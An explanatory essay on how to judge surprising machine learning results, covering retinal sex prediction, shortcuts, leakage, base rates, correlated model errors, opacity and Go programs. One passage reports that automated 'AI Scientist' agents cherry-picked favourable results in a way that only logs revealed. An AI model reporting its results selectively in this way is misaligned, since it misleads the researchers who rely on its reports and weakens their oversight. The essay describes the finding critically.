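# Surprising Results from Machine Learning: Discoveries or Errors?

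## What is a surprising machine learning result, and what can it turn out to be?

A surprising result in machine learning is an output, level of performance or product of a model that informed people did not expect. Some such results have led scientists to facts that nobody had noticed, while others came from a fault in the data or the test. The usual evidence for a model's result, a high score on examples it was not trained on, can look the same in both cases.

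One result shows most of the difficulties. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a model trained at Google on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The model could tell from the photograph alone, with few mistakes, whether the patient was a man or a woman. Eye specialists cannot do this, though they routinely look at such photographs. A later study with the same aim, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), describes the patient's sex as visible to the model but not to experts.

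### Training and testing

The Google model is a statistical learner, a program that sets its internal values by fitting many examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Specifically, it is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns a photograph's pixel values into an output number. The operations use 22 million adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. For each photograph in the collection, the program computes an output, compares it with the patient's recorded sex and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

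"Error" needs an exact meaning here. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, work through the case of a detector that has to tell electrons from protons. Each example is a list of sensor readings x with a label y, which is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The network, with weights φ, gives an output f(x), and the error on that example is (y − f(x))². An output of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the particle was a proton and 0.64 if it was an electron. The average over all n examples is the training loss:

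R(φ) = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Training lowers the loss R by repeatedly adjusting the weights φ in small steps, φ_new = φ_old − λ∇R(φ_old), where ∇R points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and λ controls the length of the step. This procedure includes no knowledge of the subject, such as electrons or eyes, so the weights can encode any feature of the examples that reduces the average error, even if it is unrelated to the subject.

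A low training loss therefore proves little. A network with millions of weights can overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. To check for this, developers test the model on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a paper on fault detection in machine bearings, describes the standard division into three parts: a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set for a single final evaluation. Poplin and colleagues followed this pattern. They stopped training when performance on a small tuning set stopped improving, and took their reported scores from two other groups: 12,026 patients of UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients of EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

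Held-out data from the same source measure only how well the model does on more of the same. When someone applies it elsewhere, there may be a distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained the model and the data it now receives. In the detector example, the training particles come from a simulator, and no simulator copies a real detector perfectly. The proportions can shift too. Duarte and colleagues note that physicists often train on equal numbers of two classes when one of them is very rare in the experiment, and the model's probabilities are then wrong. In medicine, according to *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024), it is not uncommon for a model to match human experts on one study and give no plausible prediction at all on images from another, because of differences that a person may not see.

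### AUC

A network of this type outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as "proton" or "ill". Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. Researchers can compare models without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold.

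*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that the area is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Suppose a model gives two ill patients the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person (0.4 against 0.7 is the exception), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model with no ability to separate the groups gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The retinal model reached 0.97 for sex in both groups of patients.

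The AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the probabilities from a cancer model by 100 would make even women at extreme risk appear safe, without changing the AUC. They also reject the idea that a model can be called "useful" once its AUC passes some threshold.

### Surprise depends on who is looking

If eye doctors had always been able to tell a man's retina from a woman's, the same AUC of 0.97 would have been routine automation rather than a surprise. Information theory measures how surprising an outcome is to an observer as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. The retinal result carries about 6.6 bits for an ophthalmologist who put the chance of success at 1 in 100, but only one bit for an engineer who put it at 1 in 2.

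Evans, Petroff and King (2026) build on the same idea in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*. They imagine two dissertations with identical experiments and data, one written for readers who find the results familiar and the other for readers who have different assumptions. They argue that the second teaches the world more, but they call a surprising finding "hype" if it rests on a single weak study.

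French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, hold that surprise is both a feeling and a relation between a result and the commitments that scientists bring to it. A feeling alone would be of little use for judging results. Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, likewise ties surprise to expectations that come from knowledge, and not to psychology alone. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, uses the expectations of the community of experts working on the problem. That seems right, because a result that surprises only the programmers may just reflect their unfamiliarity with the subject. By this standard, some findings in the retinal study are more surprising than others. Doctors already knew that high blood pressure leaves marks in the eye, so a model that estimates blood pressure from the retina builds on existing knowledge. Poplin and colleagues cite no such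 precedent for predicting a patient's sex from the retina.

French and Murphy also discuss a distinction that Mary Morgan, who studies the methods of economics, drew in 2005 between results that surprise and results that confound. A surprising result follows from what people put into a model, though they had not worked out that it would, while a confounding result is one that existing theory cannot explain. Morgan thought that experiments could confound but that computer simulations could only surprise, since their builders set the rules and can trace any outcome back to them. A statistical learner resembles both a simulation and an experiment. People build the program, but the examples come from the world and may contain a regularity that no builder put there, or the effects of a defect in the camera.

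### Three kinds of surprising result

Sometimes the surprising result is a prediction about a single case. Suppose a model rates a patient's retinal photograph as almost certainly diseased, but a specialist looks at the same photograph and sees a healthy eye. The model's AUC is of limited help here, because it measures how often the model scores the diseased patient higher across many pairs of diseased and healthy patients, and can't show whether this particular prediction is a mistake.

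The retinal study is a case of surprising performance, in which a model does well at a task that people thought impossible with the data at hand. The model's score is surprising even though no single output is, since a guess of "female" is right about half the time.

A model may also return a surprising product, such as a proof, a design or a move in a game. Champion describes a program by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues that searched through arrangements of crystals, beam splitters and prisms for new experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose states are linked. The program could use only two crystals. Physicists thought that each crystal gave pairs entangled in three dimensions, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program returned a design with ten. When the physicists took the design apart, they found an event they had overlooked, in which both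 crystals fire together and the photons' paths overlap. Krenn's program was a search algorithm, not a statistical learner, but the example shows an advantage that products have over verdicts and scores. People can examine a design or a proof without asking how the program arrived at it.

### What the result can turn out to be

The best outcome is a real pattern, a regularity in the thing studied that recurs when instruments, samples and methods change. For the retina, this would mean that men's and women's eyes differ in some way that nobody had described. There is decent evidence for this, because the result held in two different groups of patients. The British group was mostly white and mostly free of diabetes, while the American group was mostly Hispanic and mostly diabetic, and was photographed with several makes of camera. However, both sources had also supplied training photographs,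 so neither was new to the model. The 2023 study adds some support, reaching an AUC of 0.79 with a training set about 540 times smaller.

A surprising result can also be due to chance. A model that guesses at random on 100 cases, half of them positive, gets about 50 right. If a team tries 1,000 such models on the same 100 cases, the best will get about 66 right, which looks like a finding when reported alone. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes testing many predictors on one held-out set and reporting only the best as a well-known source of false confidence. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, which seems to cancel the statistical guarantee that held-out data were meant to give. Luck is often a serious explanation for the results of small studies, but not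 for the retinal result, with its 12,026 patients and AUC of 0.97.

An artefact is a systematic, repeatable pattern created by the interaction of an instrument or processing method with the world. Imagine that a camera's software brightened photographs of eyes with small pupils, and that pupil size differed between the men and women in the sample. Brightness would predict sex every time with that camera, but not with another. Repetition alone cannot show that such a pattern is an artefact, and philosophers disagree about how sharply artefacts differ from real patterns.

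A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but has little to do with what is being studied. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists medical examples from earlier research. Models for collapsed lung detected the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so they were identifying patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. A shortcut can also be an artefact. For example, a mark that a scanner leaves on its images is an artefact, and it is also a shortcut if a model relies on it to predict fractures.

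Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches the model in training or testing and raises its score. EyePACS had about seven photographs per patient. If a team split the photographs at random, most patients would appear in both the training and test sets, and a network could score well by recognizing eyes from the training set. Poplin and colleagues report that no EyePACS patient was in both the development set and the test set, which rules out this kind of leakage. Researchers can also cause a subtler leak by using the test set to choose between versions of a model. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* explains that information from the test set then passes into the model's design, and the final score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

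Sometimes a flawed scoring method makes an ordinary model look surprisingly good. If 5 people in 100 are ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate but identifies none of the ill people. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "proper" if a wrong model cannot be expected to score better than the correct one. Accuracy is not proper unless the decision threshold is 0.5 or equals the frequency of the disease. The diagnoses used as correct answers can also be wrong, in which case a model that reproduces the errors outscores a doctor who does not.

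Finally, a result can be true but already known. Krenn's ten-dimensional design comes close. It relied on a technique that physicists had published in 1991 and used in quantum imaging and spectroscopy, although nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement. Whether a new use of an old technique is novel enough depends on why one requires novelty.

### Opacity

If people could read what a network had learned, they could do much of this sorting quickly. Any doctor would see the mistake in a written rule such as "if there is a drain in the picture, answer collapsed lung." But trained neural networks are highly opaque, meaning that people are largely unable to follow how they get from input to output.

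The model is opaque because people cannot survey its 22 million weights and state the rule that the weights jointly carry out. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, stress that the training procedure is perfectly transparent; students write their own versions of it in a first course. The weights are open to inspection too, but only in the sense that anyone with the file can print them.

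A computation can be too long for anyone to read and still be understood. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colours are enough for any flat map, and the machine spent more than a month checking 1,834 basic cases. No person can read through all the steps, but Appel and Haken knew at every point what the program was doing and why, since it did what they would have done by hand. Duede and Davey ask the reader to imagine a neural network that sorts the same cases and has never made a mistake. We could say which case it was processing but not how it was deciding.

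Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, recounts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, in which a process is opaque to someone at a particular time if they cannot, given their nature, know all its relevant elements. Ratti connects this with shortcuts, which are hard to anticipate because the features that a network exploits often match no human concept.

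Models learn real patterns, artefacts, shortcuts and leaks alike because they all lower the error, and all of them produce high scores. Testing on fresh data does not always distinguish them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many were trained on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so they could use any difference between the collections to classify the images. Some shortcuts were also present in outside data, so a test on outside data alone could miss them.

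Maps of the image regions that matter for a model's predictions don't settle the question either. Poplin and colleagues drew such maps for each prediction, and those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, not the one that scored 0.97. Maps also don't show which feature of a region matters, and *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid parts of medical images from models, warns that with eye photographs a model may use the wrong feature in the correct region.

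### What "discovery" requires

A surprising result counts as a discovery only if it is correct, new, and supported by reasons. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. Hardly anyone disputes the first two conditions themselves, but people disagree about what satisfies the third.

One dispute is over whether a good track record is enough reason to believe a new result. Duede and Davey discuss the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has nearly always been right, others have inductive grounds to believe the next claim, but Duede and Davey deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge. Doctors have never required mathematical proof, and in medicine a long record on varied patients might be enough.

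In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists come upon an idea, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. An opaque model can be useful in discovery, and its opacity need not weaken a claim that scientists go on to support by other means. By that standard, the retinal score is a very good lead, but whoever finds how men's and women's eyes differ would have to support that claim with other evidence.

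Beyond these three conditions, some philosophers also require that people understand why the result holds, or that the result change the field's concepts. Champion argues that requiring new concepts is too narrow, because a result can redirect research without changing the existing ones.

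## How likely is a surprising result to be correct?

The chance that a surprising result is correct depends on the model's score, the base rate (the share of candidates of that kind that are true), how often false candidates pass the test, and how much searching came before the result.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab uses a model to search medical images for signs of disease that no doctor has noticed. The search gives 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real. The lab tests every candidate on a sample of patients, and 80% of the real signs and 5% of the false ones pass.

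On average, 8 real signs and 49.5 false ones pass, so only 14% of the positive findings are true. The test's 5% error rate is the share of false candidates that pass, and false candidates outnumber real ones 99 to 1, so it does not imply that 95% of positive findings are true.

A second lab then repeats the test on the positive findings, with new patients and the same rates. If its errors are independent of the first lab's, 72% of the findings that pass again are true. But suppose both labs examine their sickest patients with the same make of scanner, which leaves a faint mark on the images. If half of the false positives pass the repeat as a result, only 21% of the findings that pass again are true.

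| Stage | True findings left | False findings left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After an independent repeat | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After a repeat with a shared flaw | 6.4 | 24.75 | 21% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

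odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

P(pass | true) is the probability that a true candidate passes, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. The lab starts with odds of 10 to 990, or about 0.0101. Its test has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, which raises the odds to 0.162, a probability of 14%. An independent repeat multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 2.59, a probability of 72%. With the shared flaw, the second ratio is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, which raises the odds to 0.259, a probability of 21%.

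The ophthalmologist who gave the retinal result a 1 in 100 chance starts from the same odds as this lab and must overcome 6.6 bits of surprise. A test with a likelihood ratio of 16 provides 4 bits of evidence, so it takes two independent tests to make the result more likely true than false. The repeat with the shared flaw provides only 0.7 bits.

A test is worth little if false candidates pass it easily. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with programs that use a recording of a person's brain activity to reconstruct the picture they were looking at. Suppose judges ask only whether a reconstruction looks realistic, and 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones pass. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so passing is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to use the reconstruction to pick the right picture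 out of 100, 90% of genuine reconstructions might pass and only 1% of spurious ones, a ratio of 90.

### Where the base rate comes from

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the share of positive findings that are true as a formula:

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false candidates, 1 − β is the detection rate, and α is the rate at which false candidates pass. The share is more than half only if (1 − β)R is greater than α. Ioannidis applies the formula to a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a detection rate of 60%, a variant that just passes at the 5% level has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real, up from about 1 in 10,000 before the study.

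Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected, in a paper also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, that this model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide, though they accept that there are more false claims than many would suspect. Their objection matters here because the formula treats a score that barely passes the same as an overwhelming one. Luck can't plausibly explain a score like the retinal model's, so α has to be the rate at which flawed data or a flawed test would produce such a score, and that rate can't be looked up in a statistical table.

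The base rate is just as hard to know. If 1 in 10 of the lab's candidates were real, 64% of its positive findings would be true after one test, but if 1 in 1,000 were real, fewer than 2% would be. An expert's surprise is a fallible guess at this rate. There is some reason to take it seriously, because psychology experiments with more surprising results have tended to replicate less often, though the association is weak.

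Counting successful replications gives a rough check on the base rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 published positive claims (55%) held up when other researchers tested them again. If 55% of positive findings are true, and the original tests had the same true and false positive rates as the lab's, the base rate was about 7%. But these are social science claims, and a similar estimate for machine learning would require someone to list surprising results before knowing which ones held up.

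### How much searching came first

Testing more candidates does not alone lower the share of findings that are true. In a lab with 10,000 candidates and 100 real signs, the share would still be 14%. But a longer list often has a lower base rate, because people tend to try their best ideas first. A longer list also almost guarantees some false positives. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests of false candidates as 1 − (1 − α)^m. At α = 0.05, this is 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100.

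The same paper recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among reported findings. In the worked example this share is 86%. To reduce it to 5% without missing more real signs, the lab would need a test that wrongly accepts only about 1 in 2,350 false candidates.

Trying many analyses of the same candidate and keeping the best is worse. Suppose the lab analyses each candidate in 20 independent ways and counts it as a finding if any of them works. Practically all 10 real signs pass, but so do 64% of the false ones, or about 635. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 1.6, and fewer than 2% of the findings are true. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the actual drop would be smaller. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore count the effective number of independent analyses instead of the number of attempts.

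Selective reporting has a similar effect. If the lab reported 10% of its failed tests as findings, the share of true findings would fall from 14% to about 5%, according to Ioannidis's formula for bias. In 2005 he gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field whose methods were still experimental and whose researchers reported only their best results.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, make searching much easier. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, considers an agent that explores 10,000 configurations overnight. Mo also cites Luo and colleagues, who evaluated two open-source "AI Scientist" systems and found that the systems could select favourable results after the fact. Readers of the finished papers could easily miss this, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial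 Experiments* (2026) warns that agents could produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. Someone who sees only the winning result cannot calculate its likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on how many attempts the agent discarded.

### Repeats that share a flaw

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They found that a few successful repeats can considerably raise the probability that a finding is true. The number of failed repeats matters too. With the lab's rates, two successes in two attempts give a probability of 72%, but at least three successes in ten attempts give only 47%, because a false candidate has ten chances to get the three successes.

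Their calculation assumes that studies are independent and unbiased, but machine learning studies often aren't. Two teams may train similar networks on the same public images, or get their labels from the same doctors. If one team's model has learned a shortcut, the other's may well have learned it too.

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how it continues, make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company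 shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Taking a vote among models does not remove errors of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

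None of these figures measures exactly the chance that a false finding passes a second time, which is 50% in the worked example. For example, Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Still, the figures suggest that 5% is very optimistic for a repeat that uses a similar model.

Repeating a test with the same flaw does not help. If the 24.75 false findings left in the example also pass a third test, and that test misses 20% of the remaining true ones, the share of true findings falls from 21% to 17%. A third test without the flaw would raise the share from 21% to 81%. This is the argument for triangulation, which means testing the same claim with methods whose errors are independent.

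### Prediction and accommodation

A large network can overfit, so its fit to the training examples has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar point. On a common definition, a theory accommodates a fact if scientists used the fact to build it, and predicts the fact if they did not. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an encyclopedia article, describes predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Accommodated evidence still gives a theory some support, according to *State of the field*, a review of the debate.

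Machine learning researchers call any output a prediction. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that most correct outputs are closer to accommodations, even when the input is new to the model. Training selects a model for its fit to patterns, not to individual images. If a new image contains only those patterns, training has in effect already selected the model to get it right.

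To illustrate this, they trained a small neural network, ResNet18, to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training images were patches of stained tissue from one Dutch hospital, on which pathologists had marked the cancer. On held-out slides from that hospital, the network reached an AUC of 0.98, averaged over five training runs. It reached 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

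In the ideal case, where new patches from the first hospital come from exactly the same process as the old ones, Pizzochero and Ratti count correct outputs on them as pure accommodations. A network that relied on this hospital's way of preparing slides would do just as well on these patches. Correct outputs at the second hospital are only partly accommodations, because the cancer has similar features in both places but the staining is new. A network that relied only on the first hospital's staining would probably fail there, so success there is better evidence that the network responds to cancer.

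"Pure accommodation" seems too harsh a label for the result at the first hospital, though. The held-out slides show that the network did not merely memorize its training patches. Under this definition, ordinary scientific predictions might also count as accommodations. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, but earlier data already contained some of the same gravitational regularities. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from those data, whereas a network gets nearly everything from its examples. Their reply works for Einstein, but not for a simple law fitted to past observations, which by their standard would only accommodate the next observation of the same kind.

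### Do outputs far from the training data fail more often?

Pizzochero and Ratti also propose a "prediction score", which measures how far an input lies from the training data. Before ResNet18 gives its answer, it converts each image x into a list of 512 numbers, and images that the network treats alike get similar lists. Pizzochero and Ratti scale each list to length 1, call it z(x), and define the score as:

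S(x) = D_k(x)/√2, where D_k(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖

The sum runs over the k training images xⱼ whose lists are nearest to z(x), so D_k is the mean distance to these neighbours. None of the 512 numbers can be negative, so two lists are at most √2 apart and S lies between 0 and 1. For k = 1, a score of 0 means the network represents the image exactly as it represents some training image.

At the second hospital, with k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for wrong ones. If we picture the lists as arrows from a common point, these scores correspond to angles of roughly 9 and 15 degrees, out of a possible 90. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21, so a typical wrong output was almost as unusual as the most unusual tenth of correct ones.

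The network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, was also lower for distant images, even when the answer was correct. Among correct answers, the rank correlation between confidence and the score was −0.85 at k = 100, where −1 would mean that confidence always falls as distance grows.

These results support the claim that outputs far from the training data fail more often, so an unusual input is a reason to assume a higher error rate. For example, if false candidates passed the lab's test 10% of the time instead of 5%, the share of true findings after one test would drop from 14% to 7%.

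Pizzochero and Ratti then tested ESM-2, a model from Meta with 650 million weights, trained on protein sequences (chains of amino acids). They took 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended. They hid 15% of each chain and had the model predict the missing amino acids. For the 5,583 correct predictions, the median score at k = 10 was 0.17. They computed the score against a sample of 10,000 older sequences, and using the full training set could only have brought the nearest neighbours closer.

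The protein result shows that a large model's successes can also lie fairly close to its training data. It does not show that distant outputs fail more often, because Pizzochero and Ratti give no scores for the wrong answers. That comparison would be difficult because they computed only one representation for each protein, which gives right and wrong answers within the same protein the same score. The evidence about failure therefore comes from one small network and one pair of hospitals.

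Another problem is that the measure of distance comes from the model itself. With k = 1,000, the median score of correct outputs barely differed between hospitals, at 0.18 on held-out patches from the first and 0.19 at the second. The second hospital's images may have been similar to the training images in the ways that matter. But a network can also fail to detect an important difference, which the score would then not reflect. If a model has learned the chest-drain shortcut, an X-ray of a patient whose lung has recovered, but who still has the drain, might lie close to the training images, and the model could be confident and wrong.

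How far an input is from the training data is also different from how much the result surprises an expert. The retinal photographs were ordinary and similar to those in the training set, but the result surprised ophthalmologists. A smeared tissue slide might be unlike anything in the training set and get a diagnosis that surprises nobody. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that a model's novelty lies in the connection it finds between inputs and outputs, not in how unusual an input is. A prediction score for the retinal model might help doctors identify photographs on which to distrust it, but the score would not be evidence for or against a difference between men's and women's retinas.

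## Does reasoning differently from people make a model's results knowledge?

The base rate and the false positive rate are often little more than guesses, and some writers on machine learning offer a different kind of reason for accepting a surprising result. They claim that the result deserves credit as new knowledge because a model reasons differently from people and so may find what people can't. This is the argument from difference.

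### The argument step by step

Much of this debate builds on the work of Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Ratti uses. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) cites his warning that a theory of knowledge centred on human beings is no longer viable, because science now depends on computational methods that "transcend our own abilities". The technology writer David Weinberger presented a similar idea to general readers in a 2017 essay, *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*. He suggested that the world may be too complicated for human minds, and that a machine's model of it might be knowledge even if no person can follow the justification. M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation, argued in *Beyond Human* (2021) that human ways of representing the world no longer constrain deep learning, the training of networks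 with many layers. She calls the two incommensurable, a term philosophers of science use for theories with no common measure.

The most careful version comes from Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* They start from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's observation that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of a theory that fitted their evidence as well as the accepted one and later replaced it. They attribute these failures to human "cognitive defaults", habits of mind that shape the scientific method. A learner without these defaults could generate possibilities that the evidence allows but that no person would have considered.

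Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some real patterns lie beyond what people can perceive or would think to look for.
2. A statistical learner does not share all of these limits, because training makes use of any feature that lowers the error.
3. The learner can therefore find real patterns that people miss, and the failure of experts to see a pattern is only weak evidence against it.
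4. Where people can check the learner's answers, the answers are nearly always right.
5. So a result from the learner deserves credit as knowledge even when nobody can check it or follow how the learner got there.

Step 3 helps answer anyone who rejects a result only because experts can't see how it could be true, but it doesn't give evidence for the result. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), Humphreys realized about thirty years ago that a neural network's complexity and inscrutability need not make it less useful as a source of knowledge.

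The argument goes wrong in the inference to step 5. A learner that uses features no person would consider can also make mistakes no person would make. Buijsman and Durán mention networks that recognize objects well but become highly inaccurate when an object appears in an unusual place or pose. Suppose a learner that reasons like a person reports a pattern invisible to experts in 1 of 1,000 searches, and one that reasons differently does so in 1 of 10. Suppose also that each learner's rate is the same whether or not the pattern is real. The second learner produces a hundred times as many surprises, but the likelihood ratio is 1 for both, so a surprise from either doesn't change the odds that the pattern is real.

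Spelda and Stritecky propose that scientists compare the possibilities a model generates with their own understanding of the evidence, and then build a theory from both. They do not conclude that reasoning differently from people makes a model's results knowledge.

### Strange moves in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which was conventionally thought to give away too much territory. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind's developers later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1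 in 10,000.

AlphaGo won the second game, and professionals who studied the position came to regard its strange move as brilliant. The move's strangeness had little to do with its quality. In the fourth game, Lee surprised AlphaGo at move 78, and several of the program's next moves also baffled the commentators, but those moves were bad and AlphaGo lost. The strangeness of AlphaGo's moves was therefore not a good reason to trust them.

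Later work exposed a much larger error in another program, KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker is so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, although a moderately good human player would see the danger. The trick also worked against other strong programs, and a member of the team learned to use it to win without a computer's help.

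Defences have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. These protected against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defences, respectively, mostly with variations on the ring.

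The aim in Go is to win under fixed rules, and KataGo lost the stones and the game, so its play was a blunder and didn't just look foolish to us. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares strange behaviour by language models with a puzzle from the social sciences, where a researcher has to decide whether an unfamiliar practice in another culture is irrational or has reasons that an outsider misses. Looking for such reasons is sensible when the aim is unclear, but in Go it is clear. Most scientific results don't get such a quick and independent check, so a blunder like the ring could go unnoticed for years.

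Chess is a more encouraging case. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without records of human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people could learn. They compared the network's internal values along good and bad lines of play, and found directions in those values that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it helped a weaker version of the network choose better moves and described AlphaZero's games better than human games.

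Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first. The sample was very small, and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain part of the gain. The correct answer to each puzzle was also AlphaZero's own choice of move, so the test measured how well the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero. Still, the result suggests that people can sometimes learn concepts from a machine that reasons differently from them. Once a player can use a concept, other players can test it by playing against that player.

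### Is a good track record enough?

Step 4 of the argument does not depend on whether a model reasons differently from people, and a reliabilist would keep only that step. Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, however that process works internally. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in 2018. Buijsman and Durán explain that it extends to machine learning, so a person is justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include tests of the software, checks that results hold under small changes, a history of successful use and expert judgement.

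This is a reasonable account of how people come to trust thermometers. It handles opacity well but works less well for surprising results. Suppose a model and a group of experts answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 9.5% of the questions, and on those the model is right only half the time. If the model were right 98% of the time and the experts 90%, the model would be right in about 84% of the disagreements. In both cases, the model is less accurate on the answers that surprise people than it is overall, so a fair test would count those answers separately.

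A model can also be reliable for only a limited range of cases. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaces part of a climate model. It was accurate on its test set but could not handle sea-surface temperatures more than 4 degrees above those in its training data. They note that the reliabilist account does not explain how to combine the different kinds of evidence or how to identify the range of cases in which a model is reliable.

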